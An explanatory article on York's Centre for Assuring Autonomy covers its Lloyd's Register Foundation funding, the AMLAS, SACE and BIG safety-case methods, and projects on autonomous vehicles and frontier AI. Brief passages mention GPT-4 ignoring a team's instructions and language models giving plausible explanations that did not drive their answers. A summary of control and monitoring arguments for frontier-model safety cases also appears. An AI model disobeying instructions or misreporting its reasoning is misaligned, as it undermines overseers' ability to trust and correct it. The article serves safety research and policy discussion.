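# The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York and its funding by Lloyd's Register Foundation

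## The programme that came first, 2016 to 2023

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy is a research centre at the University of York. Its staff work on how to show that robots, self-driving vehicles and other systems that use artificial intelligence are safe enough for their intended use. It opened in April 2024, and most of its money comes from Lloyd's Register Foundation ("the Foundation"), a British engineering-safety charity. York researchers developed the Centre's initial methods earlier, in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme ("the Programme"), which the Foundation and the University funded from 2018 to 2023.

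### The Foundation and its 2016 review

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity since 2012, makes grants for research and education that protect life and property at sea, on land and in the air. Part of its income comes from the profits of Lloyd's Register, a business it owns. The business began in ship classification, in which surveyors check ships against technical rules so that owners and insurers do not have to rely on the builder's word. By 2016 it was 256 years old and also sold assurance and advice to energy, transport, food and healthcare companies.

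In 2016 the Foundation wanted to know where its grants could make a difference in robotics. It brought a panel of experts to London for two days in March, opened an online consultation, and in October published Lloyd’s Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016). (The Foundation's current web page, *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, can be read as dating the review to 2018. The cover has October 2016; 2018 is when the Programme began.)

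The panel was keen on robots, which can inspect the inside of a pressure vessel without the time-consuming work of disconnecting and venting it so that a person can climb in. But the panel wrote that a robot becomes the "limiting assurance factor" for the whole plant if nobody can show that it is reliable. This is hard to show because engineers normally certify a machine by testing it against a specification. A robot in a street or a harbour meets conditions that nobody wrote into the specification, and a robot that keeps learning in service may no longer be the machine that the testers approved. The panel suggested that one option is to finish the learning before testing and then keep it switched off, though this gives up some of what makes learning useful.

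When the University of York (2017) announced the Programme, it credited the review with finding that assurance and regulation were "one of the biggest obstacles" to gaining the benefits of robots. That is a bit stronger than the original, because the panel did not rank obstacles and also worried about skills shortages, nervous investors and public distrust. Most of its recommendations concerned assurance because it saw this as "white space" where the Foundation's money could add something. The review therefore supports the choice of topic more because it was neglected than because it was the largest problem. The topic also mattered to the Foundation's business, since the panel expected robots able to certify a plant while it runs to change how assurance firms make money.

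### Safety cases

Safety assurance means producing justified confidence, from argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. York's approach is based on the safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition, under which a safety case sets out an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular environment. Because the argument is specific to that environment, a safety case for a car on a motorway gives little assurance that the car is safe in a city centre.

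Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language from York. The main claim sits at the top, sub-claims branch out below it, and each branch should end in a piece of evidence. Assumptions and justifications hang at the side. An invented case of a delivery robot in a hospital might look like this:

- Claim: the robot is acceptably safe in the ground-floor corridors.
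  - Sub-claim: it stops before it touches anyone. Evidence: braking trials with a full load on a wet floor.
  - Sub-claim: it halts if its laser scanner fails. Evidence: a log of trials in which engineers unplugged the scanner.

Laid out like this, the argument is easier to attack. Nothing above covers a patient who trips over a robot that has already stopped.

Safety cases were widely used well before the Programme. The US Food and Drug Administration asked makers of infusion pumps for them, and international standards for road vehicles and railway electronics recommend them. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists criticisms of them: little guidance on building a good argument, a tendency to confirmation bias, dependence on the surrounding regulatory culture, and poor handling of uncertainty. York's methods directly address the lack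 of guidance. Confirmation bias is harder to correct, because a team arguing that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that supports its argument.

### What £12 million bought

The Foundation pledged £10m and the University £2m. The Programme started in January 2018 under John McDermid, a York professor who specialises in the safety of software and systems. It was initially funded for five years, though the University gives its total length as six. At the official launch that July, McDermid invited bids for up to ten "demonstrator" projects on the safety of real systems, worth £100,000 to £500,000 each (University of York, *York hosts the launch of major autonomous programme*, 2018).

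The programme had 26 demonstrators by its end, according to the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, which also reports 169 peer-reviewed papers and over 1,000 people trained. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts investment in the demonstrators at over £5.5m, or roughly £210,000 each. The Foundation does not say whether that sum includes partners' own contributions. If it all came from the £12m budget, the demonstrators took a little under half. These are the partners' own figures, and they measure activity, so they are little evidence of whether anything became safer.

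Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, reviewed 22 of the projects. Seven were in health and social care, four in road vehicles and three at sea, and the rest were in manufacturing, aviation, mining, space, farming and quarrying. They give 22 as the total, but the list in the University of York's *AAIP Demonstrators* has further health projects, including one on human-centred explainability, which probably accounts for the difference. All three authors work at York, so this is also an inside view, although a fairly critical one.

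Preston and colleagues found that only one of the 22 projects, ASSIST, applied a method for understanding the wider workplace that the technology would enter. ASSIST adapted an AI platform for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The platform came from the company Corti and had recently been piloted in Copenhagen. The team observed and interviewed people, then sorted what they learned under the six headings of a patient-safety model called SEIPS: people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and the outside world. They also mapped everyone with a stake in the system. The team used this work to recommend how the service should use the software.

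SafeSCAD addressed a problem that the 2016 panel had flagged. The panel called it a myth that even a skilled human operator can suddenly take over from a machine safely. A driver whose car has been driving itself has too much to absorb in too little time. The SafeSCAD team built a neural network to predict how a driver busy with something else would take over, including how long the driver would need to react. They then used formal analysis, meaning mathematical reasoning about the network, to quantify the randomness in its predictions. The team called its framework human-centred. Preston and colleagues disagree because, although users took part in the evaluation, the work centred on the interaction between driver and algorithm and left out the wider system.

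Both sets of findings are about method. The review doesn't report an error rate for SafeSCAD's predictor or any effect on ambulance calls, so it doesn't show whether either system would make anyone safer.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the Programme's method for building a safety case for a single machine-learning component. Hawkins and colleagues published the first version in February 2021, when they had yet to validate it on case studies.

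Researchers outside York soon tested AMLAS. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, from the Swedish research institute RISE and several engineering firms, followed AMLAS from start to finish. They believe they were the first to do so independently of its authors. Their system, SMIRK, brakes a car automatically for pedestrians on country roads and runs only in a simulator. When radar detects an object ahead, a machine-learning component uses the camera image to determine whether it is a pedestrian. The safety case covers that component.

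AMLAS has six stages, and engineers end each one by filling in a template for a GSN argument. The process involves 34 documents, data sets and other items. Six are the blank templates, and five are inputs the engineers supply, such as a description of the vehicle. The engineers produce the other 23 during the process.

In the first stage, scoping, the engineers work out what the component must contribute to the safety requirements for the whole vehicle. SMIRK has to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or by braking for a "ghost", which the driver can do nothing about. The evidence from this stage is a list of the component's requirements, with an argument tying them to those hazards.

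In stage 2 the team turns the requirements into numerical targets for the model. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK's component must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, and it may miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres. In 99% of five-image sequences, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. Reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the requirements, and the results count as evidence that the requirements are the right ones.

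Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, although AMLAS does not set an acceptable level of risk. Hawkins and colleagues treat that level as an input, which domain experts or regulators must supply. Someone other than the team therefore has to justify the target, though the team can use AMLAS to argue that it has met it.

Stage 3, on data, produces the most paperwork. The engineers set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then assemble three sets: one for development, one for the developers' own tests, and one for verification, which the developers never see. Completeness can require a lot of data. For a system that reads road signs, Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. Most practical systems will have gaps in their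 data, and the team has to say where they are and why they do not matter. The evidence for this stage is the data sets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checking them. SMIRK's images came from the simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn that this particularly weakens the negative examples, the things that are not pedestrians.

In stage 4, the developers train several candidate models, compare them on the internal test data and pick one. They hand over the model, its test results and a log of their choices. The SMIRK team learned that the formula for scoring candidates has trade-offs built in, so everyone on the project needs to agree on it.

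In stage 5, verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers use the hidden data to try to make the model fail. Their evidence is the results and a log showing that the data stayed hidden. They can use mathematical proof as well as tests, though Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge its limits. A proof that the model's answer on one image stays the same when the pixel values change by less than 0.06 reveals little about how well the model will perform in rain.

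At stage 6 the team puts the component into the vehicle, runs it through realistic scenarios and records the results. The team also logs the errors it expects and how the rest of the system will handle them. In one of the guidance's examples, a detector is right 80% of the time on a single image, and the car uses the majority result from several images in a row. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Real errors are not independent (a pedestrian behind a van in one image is usually still behind it in the next), so the gain is smaller. SMIRK also has a "safety cage" that rejects camera input unlike anything in the training data.

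Borg and colleagues found that even this narrow component, operating in deliberately simple surroundings, needed a large safety case. They also insist that nobody should ever put SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their work is good evidence that outsiders can apply AMLAS from start to finish, but it provides no evidence about accidents.

### SACE and the whole system

The AMLAS argument for SMIRK rests on the assumption, stated in the template, that the vehicle's safety requirements are correct. If "brake only for pedestrians" is the wrong rule for a road with deer, even a perfect AMLAS case will not show that.

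SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), which York published in 2022, is meant to fill this gap. It starts from the system together with its surroundings, which for a car include other vehicles, traffic lights and people nearby. Engineers work through eight stages to produce a safety case for the whole system, which includes the AMLAS case. In *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, Lloyd's Register Foundation, the programme's funder, calls SACE the first methodology to set out a detailed process for such a case. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) draws heavily on SACE for its own method, which is aimed at trains still at the concept stage.

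### What was still unsolved in 2023

The 2016 panel had asked how anyone could certify a system that keeps learning, but the Programme worked mostly on systems that do not. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release and then stay fixed, which is close to the workaround the panel had thought second best. SACE suits environments that are complex but known. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that in a truly open setting it is very hard to write down even a credible set of safety requirements, let alone a complete one.

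AMLAS also left parts of the argument unfinished. Its guidance does not develop the claim, included in its templates, that the test environment is representative enough of the real one. Readers have to look elsewhere for the claim that the component stays safe throughout its working life. The guidance also gives no rule for when the evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work on pedestrian detection that treats this as an open question.

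In one AMLAS example, a self-driving car detects fading light and hands control back to the driver, a manoeuvre the 2016 panel had warned against. SafeSCAD was an attempt to make such handovers safer, but after the Programme had ended, Preston and colleagues still concluded that York needed a separate framework for assuring how people and autonomous systems work together.

York also designed AMLAS and SACE for systems with a specific task and a specific operating environment. A general-purpose AI model has neither, and York did not introduce its main response to that problem, the BIG argument, until 2025.

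## The Centre's launch in 2024: money, leadership and status

The Programme had a new name and a new grant by the time York published the BIG argument. York announced the Centre on 3 April 2024 as a partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation to address the safety problems keeping society from the full benefits of AI and autonomy. The Centre also held a launch event in London for the maritime industry. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* describes the industry as "highly engaged" with safe autonomy.

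Much of the Centre already existed as the Programme. According to the Centre's *Our team*, its director, John McDermid, had also run the Programme, and the Programme's administrator and several of its researchers moved to the Centre. York was still using the old name in June 2024, when it credited the Programme with joint work with the Alan Turing Institute. In the Centre's *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all*, staff call the Programme a "forerunner". Lloyd's Register Foundation treats the two as one body that began in 2018 under another name, which fits the staffing better.

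The Centre's launch changed the work more than the people doing it. In its *Report and financial statements 30 June 2024* (2024), Lloyd's Register Foundation says that its original grant was for building new knowledge and turning it into assurance frameworks. The follow-on grant is for applying those frameworks to real uses of the technology, and for skills and education. This is a sensible next step, because only using the methods can show whether they make anything safer.

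The Foundation's funding ends in 2028, although "Centre" sounds more permanent than "Programme". The Foundation's accounts list the University of York as the recipient, so the Centre is probably part of the University rather than a separate legal entity.

### How £10m became £13.9m

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy calls itself a "£10m partnership". Lloyd's Register Foundation uses the same figure on its grant page, where it also lists the grant's value as £13.9m for 2017 to 2028.

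Grant records explain most of the difference. 360Giving's *University of York*, which uses data that funders publish about their own grants, lists two from the Foundation: £10,000,000 in October 2017 and £3,991,201 in January 2024. They total £13,991,201, or £13.9m rounded down. So the larger figure includes the £10m that paid for the Programme, and the Foundation's new money for the Centre is just under £4m.

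Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2023* (2023) lists £2,794,000 for York. The Foundation's *Report and financial statements 30 June 2025* (2025) lists £1,196,000 for the year to June 2024 and nothing for the following year. The total is £3,990,000, about £1,200 less than the 360Giving figure, and the accounts give amounts in whole thousands. They do not name the project, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that they refer to the same funding.

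360Giving dates the follow-on grant to 5 January 2024, but the Foundation had booked 70% of the money by June 2023. Its accounting policy may explain this. The Foundation books a grant in full once it has notified the recipient, unless a break clause still allows it to withdraw. If this grant had such a clause, the Foundation could have booked it in stages. Either way, it had decided to keep funding York well before the Centre opened.

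The phrase "£10m partnership" may be left over from 2017. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Helping develop the new autonomous world, safely* gives the same £10m figure for the Programme, and the Foundation's grant page describes the Centre as what the original partnership "is now". Alternatively, £10m could be the new Centre's budget from all sources, in which case York and any other contributors would have to provide about £6m on top of the Foundation's £4m. The first explanation seems likelier, but neither partner breaks the figure down where it uses it.

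York's share of the Centre's funding is also unclear. The university pledged £2m to the Programme, but for the Centre, the grant records and accounts cover only the Foundation's contribution.

The follow-on grant is smaller per year as well as in total. The original £10m averaged about £1.7m a year over the Programme's six years. The new £4m runs from April 2024 to 2028 and averages between £0.8m and £1.1m a year, depending on the end month, which the Foundation does not give. This need not mean a smaller team at York, because the Programme may have had only about £1.1m a year left after paying for its demonstrators.

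### A funder with its eye on the sea

York's £10m grant was once tied with a grant to the National University of Singapore as the largest the Foundation had ever made. University Philanthropy (2020) reported £40.5m in grants to British universities, or 60% of the Foundation's giving to universities worldwide. York's grant was therefore about 15% of the worldwide total.

The follow-on grant stands out less. The Foundation gave over £66m in the five years to June 2024, so York's £4m was about 6% of the total. In June 2024, the Foundation gave £4m to Seoul National University for work on future ships. In 2024-25 it made 79 grant commitments totalling over £15m, none of them to York.

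That was the first year of a new strategy, which runs to 2029 and has three priority areas: safer maritime systems, safer sustainable infrastructure, and skilled people for safer engineering. The Foundation's chairman had said the strategy would bring a focus on the ocean economy, and grants in 2024-25 reflected this, with £6.4m for maritime systems (about 43% of the total before write-backs of older grants) and £2.0m for infrastructure. The Foundation classes the Centre under infrastructure. It had previously reported on York's work under "safety of digital systems", which is not one of the new priority areas.

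The Centre's priority domains are maritime, health and social care, and automotive. Going by its news page, maritime work has had plenty of attention. The Centre held its first maritime workshop in March 2024 and published a report on the industry's confidence in autonomy that November. It has since hired Tian Gan to work on deploying AI safely at sea, and in August 2026 it sent two researchers to a congress of maritime pilots in Bali. Among the Programme's demonstrators, by contrast, health projects had outnumbered maritime ones.

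The Foundation's interests probably explain some of this, but its new strategy can't explain all of it. The March workshop took place six months before the strategy launched, and "safety at sea" was already one of the Foundation's priorities. The Centre has also kept working on health and cars, which have no obvious place in an ocean strategy, and has taken on work outside its three domains, such as the safety of a robotic arm for dismantling nuclear sites.

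The strategy may matter more in 2028, when the grant ends. The Charity Commission's *Lloyd's Register Foundation* shows an income of £572m for 2023-24, but most of that is Lloyd's Register's trading income, which the charity can't spend on grants. The charity's own income that year was £29.6m, including £20m from the business. In 2024-25 the business passed on only £5m, and the charity's income fell to £13.0m while it spent £25.2m on charitable activities. The Foundation can afford such years because it has an endowment of about £320m, but if York asks for a renewal, it may be competing with maritime projects for less money.

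### Who runs the Centre

McDermid has worked on the safety of computer-controlled systems for almost forty years. He is a former non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and has advised it on how to regulate AI. He has also advised the government on self-driving vehicles and has advised FiveAI, a company developing them.

Ibrahim Habli is research director. He works with clinicians, lawyers and ethicists as well as engineers, and much of his research concerns AI in the National Health Service. Simon Burton, who holds the chair of systems safety, is the business lead, responsible for getting the Centre's results into industrial use. He took his PhD at York, spent decades in industry, including at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch, and then directed safety research at a Fraunhofer institute.

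Ana MacIntosh, director of strategic programmes, led delivery of the Programme from 2018 to 2024. She now handles the Centre's finances, governance, operations and outside partnerships. Her duties include the Centre's "financial sustainability", which could be the hardest part of the job because the main grant is due to end in 2028. The Centre listed all four people in these posts in August 2026.

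### The Institute for Safe Autonomy and SAINTS

The Centre is easy to confuse with two other York ventures that have much larger budgets. One is the Institute for Safe Autonomy, a £45m research facility with laboratories for robotics, advanced communications and quantum communications. York opened the institute in February 2024, about six weeks before announcing the Centre.

The University of York calls the Foundation a "keystone funding partner" of the Institute. This probably refers to the Programme's grant, since 360Giving shows no separate grant for the building. University of York's *York to establish new £35m research facility for safety of robotics* (2019) had already counted the Programme's £10m as part of the wider initiative. The Foundation added to the confusion in its 2023 accounts by writing that "the centre" had spent £41.6m on creating the Institute in its first six years.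 That is more than three times the Programme's budget, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere.

SAINTS is a £16.2m centre that trains PhD students in the lifelong safety of AI-enabled autonomous systems. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, pays for it. Habli is the director of SAINTS and MacIntosh is its director of operations, so it shares leaders with the Centre.

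Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* credits the Programme with winning the UKRI money. But in its 2024 accounts, the Foundation lists SAINTS among the funds York attracted "as part of the new centre", along with a gift from the Jacobs Foundation. York announced the award in November 2023, five months before the Centre's launch, so crediting the Programme fits the dates better. Neither document shows whether UKRI would have funded York without the Foundation's backing. Adding the Institute and SAINTS to the follow-on grant would give a total of about £65m, but the Centre has just under £4m of new money from its main funder.

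### Independent of whom?

Lloyd's Register Foundation commissioned experts from the Centre to carry out a "rapid independent assessment" of the wording of a draft code for autonomous ships. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, was drafting the code, and people across the industry doubted that the code was ready. The Foundation says the findings contributed to the recognition that it needed more work.

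"Independent" presumably meant that the reviewers were outside the drafting process. They were not independent of the Foundation, which ordered the review and is the Centre's main funder. The Foundation's business, Lloyd's Register, sells inspection, compliance and advisory services to the marine industry, and the same person chairs both boards. Rules for autonomous ships could help or hurt that business, since stricter rules might create more inspection work and a delay to the code might postpone it. There is no sign that any of this influenced the findings, but readers of the assessment should know about it.

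The Centre also has ties to other companies. BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, pays for the PhD of one of its own engineers at York, and Centre staff teach courses on machine-learning safety there. They also teach regulators, including the Vehicle Certification Agency. The Centre partners with DNV, a competitor of Lloyd's Register, which suggests the Foundation does not keep York's expertise for its own business.

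The Centre has good reason to work this closely with industry, because a safety case needs detailed evidence about a system and often only the developer has it. The Centre's grant is also for applying its methods to real technology, which would be hard to do without developers. But working with companies lets them influence which systems York studies and which questions it asks, even if they don't influence its findings. Peer review, which the Centre cites as a mark of its research, is less likely to detect a missing question than a weak argument.

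The closest tie is with Ufonia, whose conversational AI is widely used in the National Health Service. Ernest Lim, who leads Ufonia's science team, is also a research student at York and the chief investigator on several of the company's joint grants with the Centre. These projects study how to introduce such AI safely, and a company insider may well be the best person to lead them. But AMLAS requires the people who verify a component to be sufficiently independent of its developers, and a project led by Lim would struggle to meet that standard for Ufonia's own product.

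## From robots and vehicles to AI in general, 2023 to 2026

In August 2020, a post on what is now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's blog described two research communities working on AI safety. The post presumably meant engineers like those at York, who ask how a particular machine could hurt someone, and researchers who worry about what highly capable AI might do if its goals differ from those of its designers. Large language models gave the two groups a common subject, because the same model can draft a medical letter and help plan a robot's route, and may also have abilities its developer never intended.

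### The Bletchley summit and after

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It was mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the University of York's *Delivering a safe and inclusive AI future for the UK*, the Programme's staff urged the government to use the safety experts Britain already had, who could help build safety in from the start by looking at the whole system around an AI model. They also wanted industry, regulators and policymakers trained to ask the right questions in time.

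The proposals recommended things that York itself supplies and described its staff as among the country's foremost experts. The argument still has some force, because aviation and nuclear engineers have decades of practice in justifying dangerous technology to sceptical outsiders. Its weak point is that this practice may not carry over to an AI model with no fixed purpose.

Governments also disagreed about who should have to justify what. Zoe Porter, a research fellow at the University of York, compared their approaches in a post for the university that November. Britain's white paper avoided new legal duties for developers, while the European Union's draft AI Act would require producers of high-risk systems to assess them before deployment and monitor them afterwards.

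McDermid took a more direct part in the international discussion. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, he reviewed the British government's paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. He then became a senior adviser to the international scientific report on advanced AI. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that the countries at Bletchley agreed to support the report and that Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. The interim version, published in May 2024, concluded that no known method gave strong assurances against harm from general-purpose AI. McDermid's role shows that the organisers wanted a safety engineer's view, but because he was one of many advisers, it shows little about how much he influenced the text.

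That December the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded six leading AI developers on their safety practices. Anthropic did best with a C, and Meta got an F. The grades covered areas like risk assessment and governance, so they measured how well companies manage safety more than how dangerous their models are. McDermid wrote on the Centre's blog that the low scores were unsurprising, and discussed what the safe deployment of frontier models would require.

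The Centre published a white paper in the same month on guardrails, which are measures that keep an AI system's behaviour within set limits, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A written instruction to the model is about the easiest kind to add, but Kester Clegg, a researcher at the Centre, had already seen such instructions fail. In spring 2024 he tested whether language models could reason about system failures as human analysts do, and he attributed the problems he found largely to GPT-4 ignoring his team's instructions.

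### What the BIG argument adds

The Centre's fullest answer to general-purpose AI came in March 2025. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, proposed a single pattern for the safety case of any AI system, from a narrow classifier to a product built on a frontier model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded:

- *Balanced* means that the case deals with safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy and equity, and admits the trade-offs between them.
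- *Integrated* means that it joins the social, ethical and technical arguments so that a reader can trace each claim to its support and see who is accountable for it.
- *Grounded* means that it keeps to long-established safety practice. The argument depends on the context of use, and the effort is proportionate to the risk.

Most of BIG's parts already existed. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* names PRAISE, SACE and AMLAS as the three methods on which it builds. PRAISE deals with ethics and is the only one that does not start from safety engineering. Porter and colleagues at York designed it for arguing from stated principles that using a system is ethically acceptable. Under these principles, the system should do good, avoid unjustified harm and respect people's autonomy, and its benefits and burdens should fall fairly on everyone affected.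 Transparency supports the other principles because people need information to check a claim about fairness.

The methods fit together because each one relies on a claim that the next can support. PRAISE needs a claim that the remaining risk of harm is tolerable, which SACE can supply for the whole system in its surroundings. SACE in turn needs a claim that the machine-learning component does its job, which AMLAS can supply. The ethical argument in PRAISE also determines which harms the engineers have to look for and who might suffer them.

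An invented example shows how the top claim connects to the evidence. A hospital uses a general-purpose language model to draft discharge letters from patients' notes, and a doctor checks and signs each one.

- Claim: it is ethically acceptable to draft discharge letters this way in this hospital.
  - Benefit: doctors get more time with patients. Evidence: a timed trial on the wards.
  - Fairness: the letters are as accurate for patients who needed an interpreter. Evidence: an audit of errors in both groups.
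  - Safety: letters that omit a recorded allergy rarely leave the hospital.
    - The doctors catch nine in ten omissions. Evidence: a trial with errors planted in the drafts.
    - The model omits an allergy in at most one letter in 500. Evidence: tests on old notes that the model has never processed.

If the hospital sends 50,000 such letters a year, the model will omit an allergy in up to 100 of them, and doctors will miss ten of those omissions. The engineers can't decide alone whether ten is acceptable. That depends on how many omissions doctors make when they write the letters themselves, and on how patients benefit from the model.

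The number also depends on the doctors continuing to check. If they get used to good drafts and catch only half the omissions, 50 faulty letters will go out each year, even though the model is as accurate as before. An argument about the model alone would not cover this, which is a good reason to make it part of a larger argument.

### Where general-purpose models fit

AMLAS would require the hospital to provide the model's training data, its development log and a justification for each. A hospital that pays to use a model over the internet has none of these. The model's developer has them but knows nothing about the hospital's wards.

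For frontier models, Habli and colleagues therefore reworked an argument from outside York. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sets out four broad ways to argue that an advanced AI system will not cause a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it had the chance to cause one. If the system is too capable for people to judge, the developer can rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust.

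Clymer and colleagues break these down into sixteen example arguments and rate each on whether developers could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. Three did best overall: monitoring, "externalized reasoning" (the system does its thinking in text that people can inspect), and testbeds, in which evaluators try out their safety methods on comparable systems. No argument got the top rating on all three measures. So BIG can show where an argument about a frontier model belongs in the safety case, but the argument may still be weak.

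BIG places this model-level argument within a case about a particular use. Habli and colleagues pay special attention to the new hazardous behaviour that can emerge from advanced capabilities, and to the open settings in which companies are deploying the models. This fills a gap, because a model that could never help to build a weapon can still fail in a particular use, for example by leaving out an allergy. But such a case needs evidence from two organisations that may not want to share it, and a developer that releases a model to millions of people cannot write a separate case for each use.

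The Foundation's phrase "world-first comprehensive" relies heavily on the word "comprehensive", because Clymer and colleagues had published their framework a year earlier. York's new contribution was to join ethics, system and model in one case. BIG also draws mostly on experience with AI other than frontier models. Yan Jia, one of the paper's authors, said in the Centre's launch announcement that it drew on real projects in healthcare, aviation and cars. That experience is a good reason to trust the upper layers of the argument, but a weaker reason to trust the part about frontier models.

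### Frontier AI in a simulated car

In April 2025 the Centre won £460,000 from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, to study frontier AI in automated driving, a field York already knew well. Simon Burton leads the project, SAFER-ADS, which works only in simulation to study how a fully automated driving system could safely use frontier AI models (Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding*, 2025).

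The Centre illustrated the difficulty with a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's machine-learning software misclassified her, misjudged her path and predicted the collision too late to avoid it. A frontier model might do better, because it may have learned more about what people do on roads, but it is also harder to test. An object classifier either recognises the pedestrian or doesn't, so engineers can set it a target, such as the 93% in SMIRK's safety case. A model that interprets the whole scene and chooses a manoeuvre often has several acceptable answers and many bad ones.

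The team planned to simulate realistic scenarios and study how safety assurance changes as the AI's task grows from classifying objects to broader functions. It also planned to build a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards and regulation. Burton argued that current ways of checking AI rely on potentially flawed data and lack the rigour that safety standards require. He also wanted the work to help define what "safe enough" means for complex AI, which AMLAS leaves to experts and regulators.

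ARIA has since changed Safeguarded AI, the £59m programme that paid for SAFER-ADS. It cancelled an £18m plan for a non-profit to develop the core machine-learning capabilities and repurposed the applications strand, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The status of SAFER-ADS is now unclear. York's other project in the programme, ULTIMATE, is more mathematical and models uncertainty in AI systems. It was still active in September 2026, going by ARIA's *Funded projects*.

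### World models and generative AI

The clearest published result from members of the SAFER-ADS team is about "world models", a term with two meanings. In machine learning it usually means an AI system's representation of its surroundings, which the system uses to predict what will happen next. In ARIA's programme it means a mathematical description that people, and later AI systems, write down. Software can then check a proof that a controller meets its safety specification in the world described. The proof applies only to that world, so if the description leaves out black ice, the guarantee doesn't cover it.

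*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four co-authors, 2026) proposes a world model of the second kind. The model describes the conditions, both around a system and inside it, under which the system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and a machine can verify. It builds on structural causal models, in which equations state how each variable depends on its causes. Engineers can use these equations to work out the effects of changing one variable, which they can't reliably do from correlations.

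Suppose fog cuts the distance at which a car's camera detects a pedestrian to 40 metres. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs about 43 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian, but at 18 metres per second it needs 36 metres and would stop in time. The model gives a speed limit for fog and the reason for it. Crash records alone might make fog look fairly harmless, because human drivers tend to slow down in it.

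All three named authors belong to the SAFER-ADS team, so the paper probably came at least partly from that project. It does not answer the project's main question, because it describes safe conditions without showing that a frontier model will stay within them.

Jie Zou followed it in June 2026 with a post for a wider audience, *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026). Zou explained that the idea attracts people who build AI for complex and uncertain settings because it promises to give a system an internal picture of its surroundings. A picture good enough for planning may still be wrong about rare events, which matter most in a safety case.

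The Centre's other recent work on generative AI has been cautious. In May 2026 Rob Alexander, a senior lecturer, wrote that the risks of generative AI are particularly acute in safety-critical work. Gricel Vazquez had argued in February that language models need to explain their behaviour if people are to trust them. Such explanations would help a reviewer if they gave the real reasons, but language models can also produce plausible reasons that played no part in their answers.

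### Harms that a safety case can miss

The Foundation funded a test of this approach from outside York, giving the research company Careful Industries £180,000 to review the safe adoption of AI. In February 2026 Careful Industries found that technically focused assurance misses social and environmental harms, and that general-purpose models are hard to assure. Its final report was due in mid-2026.

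The finding describes AMLAS fairly well, and York's researchers had partly anticipated it. BIG, published eleven months earlier, puts equity and privacy in the same case as safety. In *Our research priorities*, the Centre also asks which decisions about safety are socially acceptable, and how to trace moral responsibility when an AI system contributes to a decision. The Centre therefore has a decent answer on paper to the problem of social harms, but the BIG paper cannot show whether engineers will in practice give a fairness audit the same care as a braking test.

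Environmental harm is a harder problem for York. Its researchers accept that AI has already been linked to such harm, but a safety case covers one system in one setting. The hospital in the discharge letter example uses a tiny share of a data centre's electricity and could reasonably call its own contribution tolerable. Every other customer could do the same, and no safety case would cover the total. Some social harms, such as those from a slight bias in a model that thousands of employers use, add up in the same way. Someone has to assess these harms at the level of the model or the industry, which is awkward under BIG because it requires assessment in a specific context.

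The Centre and Careful Industries seem to agree about the difficulty with general-purpose models. The Centre responds by assuring each use of the model, which works best when the use is narrow and someone is clearly in charge of it, and worst for a chatbot that anyone can ask anything.

### Arguing for what you already believe

The older objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. The standard British example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

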